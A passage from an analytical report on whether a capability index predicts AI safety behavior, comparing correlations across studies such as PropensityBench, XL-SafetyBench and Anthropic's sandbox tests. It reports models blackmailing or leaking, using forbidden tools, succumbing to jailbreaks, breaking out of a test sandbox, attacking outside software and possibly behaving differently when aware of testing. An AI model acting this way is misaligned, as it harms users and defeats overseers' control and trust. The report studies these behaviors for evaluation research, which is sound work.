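| Sehwag and colleagues | Not using a forbidden tool | LMArena Elo | 12 | +0.10 | −0.50 to +0.64 |
| Wang and colleagues | Avoiding blackmail or leaks | MMLU and GPQA | 21 | −0.44 | −0.85 to +0.09 |
| Wang and colleagues | Avoiding blackmail or leaks | MMLU and GPQA | 40 | −0.16 | −0.54 to +0.22 |
| Wang and colleagues | Resisting jailbreaks | MMLU and GPQA | 21 | +0.08 | −0.36 to +0.49 |
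| Wang and colleagues | Resisting jailbreaks | MMLU and GPQA | 41 | +0.34 | +0.03 to +0.60 |

Chance explains more of the disagreement than the headline figures suggest. If the true correlations in the first two rows were equal, a gap as large as the one between 0.72 and 0.10 would still appear about one time in 20. The comparison is also a little unfair, because Petrova and Burden's factor combines many behaviors, whose individual quirks partly cancel out. The average loading of a single behavior on their factor is 0.74. If behaviors follow capability only through the factor, a typical one would correlate with the ECI at about 0.74 × 0.72 = 0.53. That is well within the intervals for PropensityBench and for jailbreaks in the larger panel, but well outside the interval for blackmail and leaks, so the blackmail and leaks result is the one that conflicts with the 0.72.

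The choice between the ECI and Elo probably explains little of the difference in results. *Frontier Lag* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.93 between the two across 53 models. If that also held for the 12 models in PropensityBench, a correlation of 0.10 between safety and Elo would limit the correlation between safety and the ECI to between −0.26 and +0.45. For safety and the ECI to correlate at 0.72, the correlation between the ECI and Elo in this panel would have to be below about 0.76. A correlation that low is more plausible in a panel with a narrow range of capability than in this one, which runs from Llama 3.1 8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro. The composite used by Wang and colleagues is harder to judge because it consists of two knowledge tests, which might miss the abilities that matter most for an agent.

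Four models appear in both Petrova and Burden's panel and PropensityBench, so we can also check whether the two tests disagree about the same models.

| Model | Petrova and Burden's score (higher is safer) | Harmful tool use in PropensityBench (lower is safer) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.33 | 12.2% |
| GPT-4o | 3.69 | 46.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.66 | 79.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.59 | 68.0% |

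PropensityBench and Petrova and Burden rank the four models they share in nearly the same order. Only the two Gemini models swap places, and Petrova and Burden's scores for those are almost equal. Four models are too few to prove much, but this suggests that the studies' trends differ more likely because of the choice of models than because of the behavior measured. In PropensityBench, Gemini 2.5 Pro behaved badly and is near the top of the capability range. Petrova and Burden also include newer models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, which scored above 4.5 and would raise the high-capability end of the trend.

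In other comparisons, the correlation with capability clearly depends on which behavior is measured. In both of Wang and colleagues' panels, it was about 0.5 higher for jailbreaks than for blackmail and leaks, with the same capability score and nearly the same models. Correlations varied even more across the safety benchmarks that Ren and colleagues analyzed on a single panel in 2024. The correlation also depends on how the behavior is scored. R-Judge is the clearest example, because the metric changed but the models' answers did not.

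Petrova and Burden's single factor seems hard to reconcile with these results, and the data can't fully explain the difference. The behaviors they measured share a grader, a 1-to-5 scale and a conversational format, which may make them look more alike than they are. Wang and colleagues' benchmarks had different formats and scorers, and the median correlation between them was only 0.22. Blackmail may also be unusual, since such scenarios often involve a threat to replace the AI, and self-preservation was the one behavior that didn't fit Petrova and Burden's factor. But asking a model about its kill switch is very different from giving it an opportunity to blackmail someone, so self-preservation may not explain the blackmail results.

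The most useful next study would run all three tests on the same few dozen models and plot the results against the same index. This would separate the effects of the choice of models, the behavior tested and the capability score, which existing studies mostly change together. It still wouldn't show whether capability itself changes behavior, because release date, training methods and companies' alignment practices change as the ECI rises. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) points out this problem when comparing the index with forecasting skill.

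## Whether an index predicts the behavior of the next model

A correlation describes models that researchers have already tested. To predict how an untested model will behave, we also need to know the likely error, which can be large even when the correlation is respectable. Suppose safety scores have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points across a panel. Predicting the panel average for every model, which ignores capability, gives a typical error of 20 points. Predicting from a line fitted to safety scores and the capability index reduces this to 20 × √(1 − r²), where r is the correlation. Petrova and Burden's correlation of 0.72 would reduce the error to 14 points, while the 0.34 that Wang and colleagues found for jailbreaks would reduce it only to 19.

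These figures overstate how well the index predicts a new model's behavior. The fitted line reflects both any real trend and the quirks of the models in the panel, and a new model won't share those quirks.

### Testing a prediction

A fair test makes its predictions before anyone looks at the results. It could work like this:

1. Choose a dated version of the index and keep it, since Epoch AI's refits can change old scores.
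2. Pick a cutoff date and fit the line only to models released before it.
3. Use the line to predict each newer model's safety score from its index score, and write the predictions down.
4. Run the newer models through the same safety test, with the same questions, grader and effort settings.
5. Compare the average error with the errors of some simple rivals.

An average error of 10 points is hard to judge without baselines for comparison. The easiest baseline to beat is the average of the older models. A trend line based on release date shows whether the index adds anything beyond the passage of time. The developer's previous model is probably the hardest to beat, since a company's consecutive models usually share much of their data, methods and priorities. All three baselines take less work to produce than an ECI score.

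The test also needs enough new models. If the index and a rival are equally good, the index will come closer on at least eight out of ten models about one time in 18 by chance. Ten models from two companies are weaker evidence than ten models from ten companies, because one change in a company's safety training can affect all its new models at once. A useful variant leaves out one company at a time to measure how well the index works for a developer with no track record, which may be very different from how well it works for the next Claude or Gemini.

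### The time horizon as a successful case

In a test of this kind, the index successfully predicted another ability, METR's time horizon (the length of the tasks, in human working time, that a model completes at a set success rate).

Ho and colleagues randomly chose about 60% of the models with known time horizons, fitted a straight line from the capability index to the logarithm of the time horizon, and used it to predict the time horizons of the other 40%. R², the share of variance explained, was 0.85, compared with 0.75 for a line based on GPQA Diamond alone and a median of 0.62 for single benchmarks. Six benchmarks did better than the index, but each covered at most 13 models with known time horizons, about half as many as the index.

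The fitted line was

time horizon in minutes = exp(3.69C − 4.58),

where C is capability on the WinoGrande scale. This gives about four minutes for GPT-4 (1.60) and three hours for GPT-5 (2.65). Even with an R² of 0.85, the errors for individual models can be sizable. If the logarithms of the time horizons have a standard deviation of 1.5, the typical error is 1.5 × √0.15 = 0.58, which corresponds to a factor of 1.8. A model with a predicted time horizon of one hour could easily turn out to have one of 34 minutes or 107 minutes.

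Predicting the next model is harder than predicting these held-out models. The split was random, not by date, so most of them probably had both weaker and stronger models in the fitted group. There were also only about ten of them, so another random split might have produced a noticeably different R². Still, a claim that the index predicts safety behavior would need at least a test on held-out models, whereas the correlations in the previous section only describe the panels they were computed on.

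Wang and colleagues' study comes closest to testing whether an index predicts the next model's behavior, because the correlation between capability and avoiding blackmail and leaks can be compared between their original panel (−0.44) and the 19 models they added later (+0.07). If we treat these rank correlations as ordinary linear ones and assume that both groups had the same average and spread, a line fitted to the original models would have made errors about 12% larger on the new models than guessing the average. This is evidence against the index as a predictor, but both correlations are too uncertain for it to settle much.

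### Trends that come from mixing developers

A trend can fail on new models if it reflects differences between companies. Suppose two developers, Alder and Birch, have three models each. Alder's models score 140, 145 and 150 on the index, and all misbehave in 30% of tests. Birch's score 150, 155 and 160, and all misbehave in 10%. Capability makes no difference within either company. But across all six models, the correlation between capability and misbehavior is −0.77, and the fitted misbehavior rate falls by 1.2 percentage points per index point, because Birch's models are on average more capable and also better behaved.

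Now each company releases a model that scores 10 points higher than its last one. Alder's new model misbehaves in 28% of tests and Birch's in 12%. The companies have always released models on the same dates, so the trend by release date is flat.

| Predictor | Alder's new model (index 160, actual rate 28%) | Birch's new model (index 170, actual rate 12%) | Average error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
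| Line fitted to the index | 8% | −4% | 18 |
| Average of the older models | 20% | 20% | 8 |
| Trend by release date | 20% | 20% | 8 |
| Developer's previous model | 30% | 10% | 2 |

The index predicts less accurately than the plain average despite the strong correlation, and it predicts a negative rate for Birch. Fitting a separate line for each company would solve the problem here. Real companies often have too few models for that, as the noisy within-developer correlations in Wang and colleagues' study show.

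In *XL-SafetyBench*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) give a real example of a correlation that disappears after a similar adjustment. They tried to jailbreak ten leading models in ten languages, using 450 prompts per country built around local harms. One Korean prompt is a request for help defrauding tenants under the *jeonse* system, in which renters pay a large deposit up front. The attack success rate is the share of prompts that get an unsafe response, so lower is safer. To measure general language ability, they gave each model the same 500 questions from Global-MMLU, a multilingual version of MMLU, in all ten languages.

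This produced 100 combinations of a model and a language. Accuracy on Global-MMLU correlated with attack success at −0.47 across these combinations, so greater language ability seemed to go with more resistance to jailbreaks. Choi and colleagues then removed each model's average and each language's average from both measures. For example, if a model's accuracy in Hindi is three points below its own average, and the average accuracy of all the models is one point lower in Hindi than across all languages, a shortfall of two points remains. After this adjustment, the correlation was −0.03, so models were not noticeably easier to jailbreak in the languages where they were unusually weak.

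The adjusted correlation does not show that more capable models are no safer, because removing each model's average also removes every overall difference in capability between models, including any that affects safety. The remaining differences in accuracy are also small. Average accuracy ranged only from 84.4% in Korean to 89.2% in English, and each individual score had a margin of error of about three points, so measurement error probably pulled the adjusted correlation toward zero. The scores weren't pure noise, though, since accuracy still correlated at +0.23 with noticing cultural taboos hidden in ordinary requests after the same adjustment, down from +0.84.

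The result shows that the −0.47 came from differences between models and between languages, but ten models aren't enough to tell whether capability or something else about their developers is responsible. Three developers had two models each in the study, and their attack success rates were fairly close.

| Developer | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5: 2.8% | Claude Opus 4.6: 5.9% |
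| Google | Gemini 3 Flash: 50.0% | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 43.4% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 mini: 59.2% | GPT-5.4: 47.1% |

The other four models ranged from 18.1% to 98.8%. If we predict each of the six models in the table from the other model by the same developer, the average error is 7 percentage points, compared with 19 if we use the average of the other nine models in the study. Knowing the developer helps most when that developer's models are unusual. Most of the advantage here comes from the two Claude models, which are far safer than average. For GPT-5.4 and both Gemini models, the average of the other nine was the better guess.

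### Models with similar scores and different behavior

An index predicts behavior well only if models with nearly the same score behave alike. Choi and colleagues found a clear exception in Korean. A.X-K1, a model from the South Korean company SKT, scored 82.4% on Global-MMLU, and GPT-5.4 scored 84.6%, a difference within the margin of error. Attacks succeeded 90.0% of the time against A.X-K1 and 45.3% against GPT-5.4.

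Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, both among the strongest models of October 2026, have similar ECI scores but differ greatly in how often they guess. Mantell and Stewart give their scores as 169 and 166, a difference of less than three months of frontier progress. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports hallucination rates on AA-Omniscience of 50% for Opus 5.5 and 4% for Argon. A straight line through both models would rise by about 15 percentage points per ECI point and predict an impossible hallucination rate of 127% for Claude Fable 5.2, which scores 174.

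Effort settings probably don't explain the gap. Opus 5.5 ran at "max" effort and Argon at "high", which is Argon's highest setting, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). But the ECI scores are published without effort settings, so they may describe slightly different configurations. On Artificial Analysis' own Intelligence Index, Opus 5.5 scores 58 at maximum effort and Argon scores 50 at high effort, so the two may be further apart in ability than the ECI suggests.

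Gemini 4 Carbon, which Google began rolling out to selected users in October, is a closer match for Opus 5.5, with a score of 59 on the same index. Its hallucination rate was 11%. Removing the index's non-hallucination component changes the scores only slightly, to 57.4 for Carbon and 58.4 for Opus 5.5. Predicting Carbon's hallucination rate from Argon's would have given an error of 7 percentage points, compared with 39 if predicted from Opus 5.5's, the leading model on the index until then.

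The rate also depends on the version of the test. After Artificial Analysis revised the questions, the rate for Google's Argon fell from 15% in September to 4% in October, while the rate for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra only fell from 51% to 50%. The large difference between the two models appears in both versions, but comparing a September figure with an October one would be misleading.

A model can hallucinate less than another and also know less. Opus 5.5's overall AA-Omniscience score of 48 implies it answered about 65% of the questions correctly, against 48% for Argon. But it also answered about 17% of all the questions wrongly, against about 2% for Argon. A general capability index can't predict how a developer will trade off more correct answers against fewer wrong ones.

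### A large change between two releases

A developer's previous model is a poor predictor of the next one when the developer changes something important. Anthropic tested its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox and counted how often they used credentials or files from outside it. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, November 2026) reported that Claude Mythos 5 did this in 39% of scenarios and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. A prediction based on Mythos 5's rate would have been off by 36 percentage points.

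Capability rose at the same time. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* that Mythos 5.2 is better at finding security vulnerabilities. Claude Fable and Mythos share the same underlying model, so Epoch AI's scores for Fable can stand in for Mythos, though Fable's safeguards may lower them. Fable 5.2 scored 174, above Epoch AI's interval of about 159 to 166 for Fable 5.

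The same sandbox test gives a reason to doubt that capability made the model much better behaved, even though a line through these two models would suggest it did. Opus 5.5, with an ECI score of 169, broke out in 3.3% of scenarios, so nearly all of the improvement was already present in a model five points weaker than Fable 5.2. Capability could still be responsible if the behavior changed sharply somewhere in the 160s, but a change in training is at least as plausible.

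During UK AISI's July test, Mythos 5 attempted to attack outside software. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the company's estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. It describes Mythos 5.1 as more capable than earlier models but reports mixed results on standard safety tests compared with Mythos 5. Those results are hard to reconcile with the idea that greater capability improves all safety behavior.

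Awareness of being tested could also have lowered the new model's rate. Suppose it affected the model's choices in 43% of sandbox runs, the share cheema reports for Anthropic's behavioral audit, and the model behaved perfectly in those runs and exactly like Mythos 5 in the rest. The model would still have used outside credentials or files in 22% of scenarios (0.57 × 39%), so awareness would explain less than half of the drop. It could explain more if the sandbox was easier to recognize as a test than the audit scenarios were.

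Comparing two finished models can't show whether training or capability caused a difference in their behavior, because the models differ in both. Anthropic could help separate the two causes by training two versions of one model, with and without the new safety training, and running both through the sandbox test. If the versions scored the same on the index but behaved differently, the safety training would explain the difference. Testing a single model repeatedly during training would also help, especially if its behavior changed abruptly while its capability rose smoothly.

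Most new releases probably don't change safety behavior dramatically. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes the model's results on standard safety tests as broadly comparable to those of Opus 5, so Opus 5 would have been a good predictor overall, but a worse one for individual behaviors. Opus 5.5 did better in long conversations about biological weapons and worse in those about surveillance and influence operations. It also refused malicious requests less often than any other model in one of Anthropic's tests of AI agents.

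Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) uses experience with earlier Anthropic models as one reason to think that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely in the current ones. It lists as one limitation of its assessment that capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale.

### Predicting beyond the data

A trend line is most reliable near the middle of the data it was fitted to, and Fable 5.2's score of 174 is far above the scores of the models behind the published safety trends. OpenAI's o3, one of the strongest models in PropensityBench, has an ECI score of 147, according to Epoch AI. That is 27 points below Fable 5.2, a slightly bigger gap than the one between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Petrova and Burden published in February 2026, and Gemini 3 Pro, a leading model from the previous November, scores 154. The strongest models in their panel therefore probably scored in the 150s, some 15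 to 20 points below Fable 5.2.

The composite that Wang and colleagues used is close to saturation because the best models already score above 90% on GPQA.

If the trend really is a straight line, the typical error in predicting a model with capability x is

s × √(1 + 1/n + (x − x̄)²/((n − 1)v)),

where s is the typical distance of models from the line, n is the number of models in the panel, x̄ is their average capability and v is the variance of their capability. Suppose 19 models have an average ECI of 140 and a standard deviation of 10. The error is then 1.03s for a new model at 140 and 1.30s for one at 174. That is an increase of only about a quarter, which may seem reassuring.

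But the formula assumes a linear trend, which can't continue forever on a scale with a maximum. Suppose the safety scores of the same 19 models, on a scale from 1 to 5, average 3.7 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and correlate with the ECI at 0.72. The line predicts 4.9 for a model with an ECI of 174 and an impossible 5.1 for one at 180. An S-shaped curve would avoid impossible scores, but it would still assume that the trend keeps its direction.

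Choi and colleagues' results in Turkish show that this assumption can fail badly. Kumru-2B, a small Turkish model, scored 23.1% on Global-MMLU, about the same as guessing, and attacks succeeded against it 17.6% of the time. It gave an irrelevant or incoherent reply to 44.7% of the attacks, so much of its apparent safety came from its inability to answer properly. Trendyol-8B, a better Turkish model, scored 69.1%, and attacks succeeded 96.9% of the time. A line through these two points would predict an attack success rate of more than 100% for the ten leading models, which averaged 84.5% on Global-MMLU. Attacks actually succeeded against them 39.1% of the time on average. As capability rose, models first became able to give harmful answers, and then the strongest ones, which had different developers, were more likely to refuse.

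Predicting the behavior of a model that doesn't exist yet adds another source of error, because forecasters must also predict its index score. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, so a gain of 14 points a year would have put the frontier at about 168 in November 2026. Fable 5.2 scored about six points higher, and Bogaart and colleagues also describe it as above the earlier trend. If misbehavior changes by one percentage point per ECI point, a six-point error in the index score puts the predicted misbehavior rate off by six percentage points, even if the safety trend is exactly right.

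### Using the index as one predictor among several

A capability index can be useful without being the best predictor, because it may improve a prediction that also uses the developer's previous model. Suppose the new model's safety score has a correlation of 0.8 with the previous model's score and 0.5 with the index. How much the index adds then depends on how strongly it correlates with the previous model's score.

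| Correlation between the two predictors | Variance explained by the previous model alone | Variance explained by both | Reduction in typical error from adding the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64% | 65% | 2% |
| 0.2 | 64% | 76% | 18% |

In the first row, the index mostly repeats what the previous model already shows, while in the second it adds new information. A correlation of 0.5 between an index and behavior therefore isn't enough to tell whether the index is worth including. Researchers would have to check whether adding it reduces the prediction error on new models. They also can't add many predictors to a panel of 12 or 19 models, because the fit would start to follow noise.

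The index should be most useful for a company's first model, when there is no earlier model to base predictions on. It should also help predict outcomes that depend partly on ability, such as how often an agent that attempts a harmful task completes it. An unexpectedly large jump in the index is a good reason to repeat old safety tests, even if nobody can predict whether the results will improve or worsen.

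Once a model exists, running the safety test is usually better than predicting the result. An ECI score takes at least four benchmark runs, and a developer that can run those can normally run a safety test as well. Predictions matter mainly before training is finished, when companies and governments have to decide which safeguards to prepare, and for behavior in real use that tests may not capture. Predictions also take longest to check in these two cases.
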